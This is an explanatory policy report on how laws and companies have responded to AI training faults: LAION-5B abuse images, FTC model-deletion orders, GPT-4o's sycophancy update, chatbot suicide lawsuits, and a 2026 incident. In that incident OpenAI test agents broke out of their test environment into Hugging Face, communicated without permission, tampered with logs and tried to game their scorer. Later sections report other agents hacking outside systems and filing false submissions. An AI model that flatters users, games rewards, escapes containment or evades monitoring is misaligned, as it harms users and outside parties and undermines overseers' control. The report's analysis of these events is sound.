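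That is about one link in 1.8 million. A generator that has learned about children and about adult pornography can combine the two without having seen an abuse image, but Thiel thought the images probably still had some influence, especially where the same victim appeared repeatedly. Under the counterfactual test, removing the images might not have stopped the models from producing such material, although removing them was obviously right.

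LAION took the list offline immediately. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that child protection groups and Stanford had helped it identify. Nobody could recall the copies others had downloaded, or the models trained on them. In September 2024 six organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a voluntary pledge to the White House to source their datasets responsibly and protect them from sexual abuse images.

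In November 2025 the British government went further, proposing changes to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised developers and child protection groups test whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse. Creating such an image is a crime in Britain even as a test, so developers could not lawfully check their own models. The government cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, whose reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year. The proposal permitted tests of trained models but did not require anyone to check training data.

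The EU's July amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child abuse. The ban starts in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The law's introduction refers to the rapid spread of "nudification" apps. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had also caused an international scandal at the start of the year by undressing women and children in photographs, which probably helped the ban pass. So recent misuse led to a binding rule within months, which the discovery in LAION-5B had not done in over two years.

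Even this ban affects training only indirectly. It explicitly lets developers build systems that can produce such images, but restricts selling and using those systems. A company can't sell a system that foreseeably produces the images unless it has reasonable safeguards. "Data cleaning" is one of the safeguards the law suggests, but a company might meet the requirement by filtering the model's output instead.

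### Orders to delete models

Under existing law, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand that a company delete data it obtained by deceiving people, along with any model it built from them. The FTC relies on a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices that Congress passed in 1938, in the same act that gave it control of drug advertising. The idea is that a company should not keep the profit from a deception, and a fine alone might be cheaper than collecting data honestly.

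An early example was the FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used customers' photos to develop facial recognition that it sold to businesses. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models as well as the photos. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over health data from children as young as eight.

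These cases concerned data that the companies had no right to use, and the models may have worked well. The case of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is closer to one of faulty data. Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, often with poor photographs, and staff followed or accused innocent customers. False alarms were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In December 2023 the FTC banned the chain from using the technology for five years and told it to delete the photographs and any models developed from them.

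Deletion is harsher on a company than anything in AB 2013. But each settlement binds only one company and sets no rules on what data others may use. The FTC has also used deletion mostly on fairly small models. Destroying a leading language model because a fraction of its data was unlawful would cost far more, and a court might find that disproportionate.

### Making developers pay for faulty data

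Legislators could also leave the choice of data to developers and make them pay when that data causes harm. In the 2019 law review article *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*, Pasquale proposes that companies compensate people harmed by inaccurate or inappropriate training data. If a company used such data repeatedly or knowingly, courts could add punitive damages. One of his examples is software that detects skin cancer less well on dark skin.

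Pasquale does not expect judges to work out good data practice by themselves, partly because companies settle most cases before a court rules. He wants regulators to set standards that courts can use to decide whether a developer was careless. A basic standard would require developers to record where every dataset came from, as American health organisations should with patient data. He imagines a company in 2025 using a voice database from 2020 for an important purpose, even though better ones covering more accents are available. The company would be at fault, but without records nobody would know to check the database.

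Kretschmer and colleagues go further and would replace much of the AI Act's advance regulation with liability. They divide it according to how a data problem arises and whether the system keeps learning after release:

| Source of the data problem | Trained once | Continually updated |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the companies' and users' control, such as a change in the world | Developer | Developer |
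| Strategic behaviour, such as an attack on the data | Deployer | Developer and deployer together |

If a country redesigns its number plates, the developer of a plate reader for car parks should update the reader. If a driver fools the reader with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. For a chatbot that learns from its users, the developer and the company offering it would share liability for poisoned data. Microsoft both developed and offered Tay. Developers of continually updated systems could avoid liability only if they had disclosed enough about their data.

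An obvious objection to requiring error-free training data is that developers can't check everything. Looking at each image in LAION-5B for one second would take one person 185 years. Kretschmer and colleagues go further in criticizing the 2021 draft of Article 10. They argue that a developer would need to know the truth about everything in a dataset to know that it has no errors, and that even a perfect dataset would go out of date. They also warn that demanding perfect data could discourage investment.

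The final wording of Article 10 partly answers this objection, since it requires only the best possible effort. The objection is also weaker against liability than against a ban on errors, because a developer can decide which checks are worth the cost and insure against the remaining errors. Some checks are also cheap, such as the one Thiel used to find abuse images among billions of links by comparing them with a list of known ones. LAION could have done the same before publishing. Pasquale expects companies to prefer disclaimers that warn customers about flaws in the data, but he replies that courts already let people who buy food expect its ingredients to be safe.

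Proof is a bigger obstacle to liability, because a victim would normally have to show that the data caused the harm, and the methods for tracing a failure to its data are expensive and often unreliable. A revised EU directive on defective products will make this easier for software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for careless use of AI.

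### What moved the legislators

These rules largely reflect the concerns that prompted them. Copyright holders mainly wanted to know what companies had taken, and they got disclosure requirements. Concern about discrimination led to the duty to use representative data. Privacy regulators punished companies for using data they had no right to use. The Chinese government filters out what it doesn't want people to read. None of these rules was mainly a response to sudden physical harm from a model that had learned something false.

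Copyright holders had several advantages over the victims of most training faults. They knew or strongly suspected that they had been harmed, and they already had trade associations and lawyers. They did not need to trace a model's behaviour back to a particular document, because the copying itself was the injury. The people whom the skin cancer app failed would have had none of these advantages until the inquiry reported.

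A legislature can clearly regulate training without a catastrophe, in response to research, lobbying or fear of a new product. But the rules in force in democracies mostly require developers to describe their data, and Article 10, which would require them to improve it, has not yet taken effect. China's rules are strict about content and already apply, but they depend on a government with an unusually strong interest in what models output.

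A disaster might still affect the stricter rules. The EU could postpone Article 10 partly because no recent accident made the delay embarrassing. If errors by a hospital's AI system had killed patients in the spring of 2026 and investigators had blamed its training data, legislators would have found it much harder to give developers of medical AI another year to comply.

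## Chatbots trained to please their users

Laws on training data mostly leave out the reward signal, which can also teach a model harmful behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rewards it used to train ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model exploits quirks in the people who judge its answers instead of improving the answers.

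### How users' ratings changed the reward

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

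For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and the model can either criticise it honestly or praise it.

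| | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Once the ratings count for more than a third of the total, praise scores higher, so training favours it. Neither signal has changed, and nobody at the company has decided to make the model flatter people.

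OpenAI blamed the sycophancy only partly on the ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they mattered.

### Why the tests missed it

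Before the release, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, although the company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It had no test for sycophancy at this stage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update.

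The trial with users was a poor check because, like the new reward, it counted users' approval as success. A model that flattered people would do well on both.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took these steps without an order from any regulator, and also voluntarily promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

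### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The sycophantic update came out 13 days later, so it cannot have caused his death. His parents blame the design and testing of an earlier version of the same model, GPT-4o. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported.

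In October they filed a *First Amended Complaint*, which alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep people talking. It cites the model's memory for personal details, its human-sounding expressions of sympathy and its tendency to validate whatever users felt. It also quotes OpenAI's first post about the April update as an admission, but the post is weaker evidence than it seems because it describes a version of the model that Adam never used.

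The allegations about testing relate more directly to his case. According to the complaint, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week in 2024 so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before Google presented a rival model. The plaintiffs infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested the model mostly with single questions. GPT-4o handled 100% of requests about self-harm correctly in those tests, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. The later test also used harder examples, so length may not explain the whole difference, but people in distress tend to have long conversations.

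The family's lawyers also say OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules. Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that the 2022 training guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with guidance to stay in the conversation without encouraging or enabling self-harm. The lawyers call the new instructions contradictory. The newer approach has some merit, since a flat refusal could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, but it depends on the model behaving well throughout the conversation.

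OpenAI conceded part of this point in a blog post on the day the parents sued, writing that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". But in its formal answer to the lawsuit that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed misuse of the product. It said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that its terms did not allow people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

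### The lawsuits in late 2026

Other families had already sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. The best-known case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in 2024. Character.AI and Google settled several suits involving minors in early 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Settlements compensate families without a court deciding whether a chatbot's training contributed to a death.

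In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The request for coordination discussed eight cases, five of them over deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of those who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A related federal suit is going ahead separately.

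These cases are still at an early stage. Another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Families and former users filed more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that same month, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Misleading safety claims may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state has to show that the product was less safe than the company said but may not have to show which training reward made it unsafe.

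### California's first chatbot law

Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025, and a committee considered it on 8 April, three days before Adam Raine died. In *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for that hearing, Padilla cites the Florida teenager's death as proof of the danger. The analysis also quotes an article about the addictive effects of sycophancy, so legislators had encountered the idea before OpenAI's update made it widely known.

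At that point the bill contained two provisions that might have affected training. The first would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, or from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals as slot machines do. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise engagement would have found this hard to comply with. The second would have required regular outside audits.

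Both provisions had gone by the time the governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the final text, covers disclosure and crisis responses:

- A company must tell users that a chatbot is not human if they might reasonably think it is.
- It must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and referring people to crisis services.
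- If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.
- From July 2027 it must report each year on its crisis referrals and procedures.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law does not require age checks or regulate training. The publicity around Adam's death may have helped the bill pass, but the final version left out the provisions that came closest to regulating the reward signal.

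### Federal action

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. Some of these questions relate to how chatbots are trained, but the inquiry only gathers information and sets no rules on disclosure, age checks, crisis responses or training.

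In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. It would require companies to check users' ages, keep minors away from AI companions and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. A year later Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and President Trump had warned states not to regulate it.

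### The state laws of 2026

States continued to regulate chatbots anyway. On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

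The California Legislature's *SB 1119* would also restore the audits that SB 243 had lost, and it would regulate one part of training practice, the choice of what to test. The version legislators were considering in June would require companies, starting in July 2027, to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. The assessment must include test results for each kind of harm the law covers. It is unclear whether this would have caught the April 2025 update, because OpenAI had expected that update to be fairly subtle and might not have treated it as a substantial modification.

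New York went further in regulating what a chatbot may do. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from offering minors 12 kinds of unsafe feature, including "flattery or sycophancy", claims to have human feelings, encouragement to keep secrets, and putting engagement ahead of safety. Companies must check that users are adults before offering them such features. The governor signed the law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The Federal Trade Commission had already demanded similar deletions under a much older law.

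| Measure | What it mainly governs | Connection with training |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Disclosure and crisis responses | None |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Nothing yet; it collects information | Asks about testing and engagement |
| GUARD Act, federal bill | Age checks and disclosure | None |
| SB 1119, California | Time limits and crisis responses | Requires risk assessments and audits |
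| S. 9051, New York | Chatbot behaviour and age checks | Bans a behaviour that training can cause; allows some models to be destroyed |

### Whether the children's deaths mattered more

Within about a week of releasing the update, OpenAI admitted to a training fault that affected a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company still disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. If lawmakers responded mainly to well-established faults in training, they should have reacted more strongly to the update than to the death.

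California named its second law after Adam. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York bill, said lawmakers had to prevent deaths like Adam's, and that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Legislators acted before a court had decided the cause of his death. A California State Senate announcement of Adam's Law states as fact that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

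The victims' ages seem to have mattered too. Three of the five people whose deaths the request for coordination cited were adults, and adults were just as exposed to the April update. Yet New York's ban on flattery and California's new time limits protect only minors. This fits Gill Whitehead's prediction at the Dublin panel that harm to children would lead to more regulation.

The comparison somewhat understates the influence a training fault could have, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and left legislators with little to fix. Lawmakers in both states were also already trying to protect children from social media, so they had a model to copy and existing allies. OpenAI's admission had some influence, since it gave the Raines' lawyers something to quote and probably made "sycophancy" a more familiar word. But it seems very unlikely that California or New York would have passed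 these laws over a badly weighted reward signal if no child had died.

### Whether a rule on behaviour can change training

A ban on flattery may affect the rewards used to train chatbots, even though it doesn't mention rewards. The attorney general also doesn't have to prove what in training caused a failure, only to show what the chatbot wrote.

The company can then choose how to comply. It can tell the model not to flatter children, as OpenAI did in its first repair that Sunday night, filter the answers, or retrain the model with different rewards. Instructions are the cheapest option, but they may not be enough for a very popular product. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to minors in New York, and instructions cut the share that break the law from 1% to 0.1%. That still leaves 1,000 illegal replies a day. If a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty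 would be $25 million a day. A court is unlikely to impose that much, but even a small fraction would give the company a good reason to examine its reward signal.

The incentive has limits. A company could train a separate version for minors and keep rewarding flattery in the adult version, or exclude minors altogether. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which could make the law hard to enforce. A chatbot that praises a good essay is presumably no more sycophantic than a teacher who does the same, but the statute does not define where praise becomes sycophancy.

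Companies may also train their models to pass the regulator's test. If the test counts compliments, developers can penalise compliments while the model still endorses a teenager's worst ideas in a neutral tone. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect, making its model mention shortcuts less often but not take fewer of them. An auditor would be more likely to notice if the tests included long conversations and the company had to disclose what it rewarded, but New York's law requires neither. The law's power to destroy algorithms might not help, because it applies to models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and companies can collect thumbs-up ratings legally.

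## The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 and the government response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, but did no physical harm. OpenAI later found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour in training. This is the closest case so far to a serious incident traced partly to training.

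### What the training had rewarded

The main account of the cause is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), released on 26 August with a longer technical report. Both describe faults in reinforcement learning, which had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by methods nobody intended.

The technical report gives two examples. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original into its answer and got the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time.

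The second task was broken because no permitted action could complete it. Broken tasks are dangerous in training because they reward only attempts that break the rules. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at one. In 990 of them the agent stays within the rules, fails and scores 0. In the other 10 it breaks the rules and scores 1. Training makes the behaviour in those 10 attempts more likely. On a sound task, honest attempts would earn rewards too, so training would also reinforce staying within the rules. Rewards on broken tasks all push the model in the same direction, like the systematic data errors that Choi describes. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says its training runs are too large and its infrastructure too unstable to guarantee that every task has a proper solution.

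OpenAI then searched the models' written reasoning from past training. During one of the runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the break-in, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses. They had also learned, in rare cases, to communicate with other agents without permission. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The company thinks the habit came from exercises that deliberately taught agents to work together. The trouble therefore came partly from a bad reward and partly from the model applying a useful lesson where it shouldn't have.

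The agents' behaviour in July fits this account. METR and Redwood Research, the outside reviewers, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it appear that they had solved the problems properly. OpenAI says its scorer never checked how an agent reached an answer, so the break-in could not have improved a score.

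OpenAI wrote only that the rewards "may have contributed" to what happened. Its evidence is that training rewarded some of this behaviour and that the behaviour became more common as training went on. It did not report retraining the model without those rewards, which would test the link directly. Google had at least compared two training runs when it traced an accidental penalty in its own training.

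### Causes outside training

The evidence about safeguards is stronger. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual protections to measure the models' full hacking ability. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems it isn't authorized to access, and ran it with and without the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. Including them could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

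That is close to a counterfactual test, but it doesn't rule out training as a cause, because instructions can suppress a habit that training created. They also may not suppress it completely. METR and Redwood counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack. A hundredfold reduction, applied evenly, would have left about seven, and these agents passed on what they discovered.

OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Instead, it took the company about a week to learn what its agents had done, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.

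Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue. The test environment's isolation then failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in it.

The choice of test made matters worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. OpenAI had also let some agents work on a problem for far longer than its customers can.

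Commentators blamed different causes from this list. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2026) that the models had stuck to their assignment but pursued it in an aggressive, unintended way. Newport blamed OpenAI's haste, citing a *Financial Times* report that the company was using more aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic and had been warned that this could lead to a hacking incident. Within days, the blogger Zvi argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better safeguards would not be enough and that developers had to fix training itself, which he said nobody knows how to do.

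### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic soon reported that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, and by September it had reported a fourth case. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* says that both companies had mistakenly given their agents internet access during tests, which is a different fault from rewarding the wrong behaviour.

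Two later cases became known for how slowly the companies reported them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. In the other case, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the break-in to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox.

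In October Anthropic said that a model practising on a copy of a government form had gone to the real State Department website when the copy failed to load, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Another of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

These incidents all did far less harm than Piper Alpha or Seveso, and most of the hacks exposed no personal data. But several leading developers had such incidents within a few months, so lawmakers could hardly blame the first one on a single careless company.

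### Measures that came first

Several rules that people now associate with the incident predate it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require incident reporting, were already law. The timing of a similar Illinois law, SB 315, is less clear. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, reports that the governor signed it in July, the same month as the break-in. But Illinois legislators normally finish their session at the end of May, and OpenAI did not announce its role until 21 July, so the legislators had almost certainly voted before anyone knew about the break-in.

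These laws have done little so far. The New York and Illinois laws take effect only at the start of 2027. California's is in force and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three states define an incident in essentially the same way, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

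The Hugging Face case shows how an alarming event can fall outside a law's scope. The agents tried to tamper with records of their actions, which looks like the kind of deception SB 53 covers. But OpenAI found little evidence that the tampering was meant to mislead human reviewers and not just the automatic scorer. The law also requires that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether it did.

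The US government had also started to change its policy before July. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, President Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, and his administration favoured a hands-off policy. But in June 2026 he signed an order letting the government examine powerful models before their release. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, and he cut this to 30 after companies and investors objected. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had also begun work on AI incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May, which grew out of a 2025 White House plan.

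The European Union's AI Office gained powers on 2 August to evaluate the most capable models and restrict access to them. The AI Act had set that date two years earlier, so the timing was a coincidence. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, noted that the powers would arrive days after the news from OpenAI, and that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

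### What the companies changed in training

The developers themselves made the quickest changes to training. Anthropic paused training in late July. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever its most capable models use tools in reinforcement learning.

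OpenAI is also changing what it rewards by adding scores that depend on how an agent completed a task and give credit for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely. In the invented example above, the 10 attempts that broke the rules would lose their reward, and honest attempts that reported the fault would gain one.

This is difficult because a developer doesn't always know which tasks are broken. Suppose a solution earns 1 point and stopping earns 0.3, whether or not the task has a solution. An agent that maximises its average score should stop whenever its chance of success is below 30%, so it would abandon many hard problems that it could sometimes solve. If stopping earned only 0.05, the agent would rarely give up, but a forbidden method with a 10% chance of success would earn more on average than stopping unless the scoring reliably detected it. Customers want persistent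 agents, so a company has a commercial reason to keep the reward for stopping low.

OpenAI paused training again in September. *Calls for AI safeguards grow as OpenAI pauses training* (Wilson, 2026) reports that on 25 September the company disclosed a review of how its agents had behaved on federal government websites over the summer, and halted training of its newest models within hours. At the Department of Education, agents had found access keys to government data, although they collected only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they had reposted freely available information elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

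No regulator had ordered any of these pauses. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

### From subpoenas to the White House accord

State attorneys general were the first officials to act. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the break-in, and others asked the company to preserve documents. They were enforcing existing law. Their inquiries might extend to how OpenAI trains its models, since investigators can demand internal records. But the main federal hacking statute fits the case badly because it requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, and no person at OpenAI appears to have intended this.

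By September, pressure for new rules was growing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would welcome safety requirements for the leading laboratories. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said development needed to slow down. Bill Gates called on Congress to make safeguards compulsory, while Trump dismissed demands for new AI laws as a "hoax". According to Wilson, Reuters described a sudden groundswell of support for federal action after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

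Polls don't show clearly how much the incidents changed public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 17 to 20 September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. But support for a slowdown was already high in July 2023, when 72% of American voters preferred one in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. The questions were different, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't mean that support fell. Together, the polls suggest that the incidents gave politicians a reason to respond to a worry that already existed.

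The federal government responded on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role. Trump and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so in official American documents "super intelligence" now covers ordinary AI systems too.

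Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should have internal controls, a separate internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment "during training and deployment". The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, which is plainly a response to the summer's incidents.

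The accord is the only American federal response so far that asks companies to monitor how a model's behaviour develops during training. It doesn't specify what to look for or what to do about what they find, and it isn't legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) compares this with his simultaneous support for building data centres quickly, which had become unpopular in many communities before the November elections.

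The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Amodei calling it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The signed text says it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the break-in.

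### The task force and the October guidance

In early October Trump set up a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic's disclosures about the visa applications and the false police tip, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that at its first formal meeting the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures.

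The word "must" overstates the legal requirement. Fischer and Presta find no federal statute that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. A developer that depends on government contracts and goodwill may well comply anyway, but a company that refused would not obviously be breaking any rule.

The day after that meeting, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices, including preparing technical controls, monitoring for unexpected activity, notifying the government and informing the public. Its most useful contribution is probably its definition of a control incident, which occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the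 agent into those actions.

The definition is much broader than the one in SB 53 because it does not require harm to anyone outside the company. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable risk of one, and it provides channels for reporting both. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May would very probably have qualified under this definition. If the guidance had existed and OpenAI had followed it, the government would have heard about the problem weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

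Gwern worried that people would treat harmless failures as jokes or bugs to patch rather than as warning shots. The guidance at least asks companies to write such failures down, keep the evidence and look for the root cause before starting again. But Hoefer points out that a frank report would list what went wrong and when engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to read. Companies might therefore investigate less thoroughly or write less down.

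The guidance has "training" in its title, but covers it mostly as the setting for an incident. The ten practices address containment, monitoring and response, and build on the agencies' existing advice on computer security. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. None of the practices specifies what developers should reward, though a search for the root cause could still lead back to the reward signal, as it did at OpenAI.

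### The European investigation

On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged the companies' disclosures about their agents' hacking insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying the office had asked about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". She did not mention rewards or training data.

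This enforces a binding law and, unlike the American accord, could end in a large fine. But Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies at all. The Act's duty to report "serious incidents" depends mainly on harm that has already happened, and the break-in arguably caused none of the kinds it lists. The Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but that guidance isn't binding.

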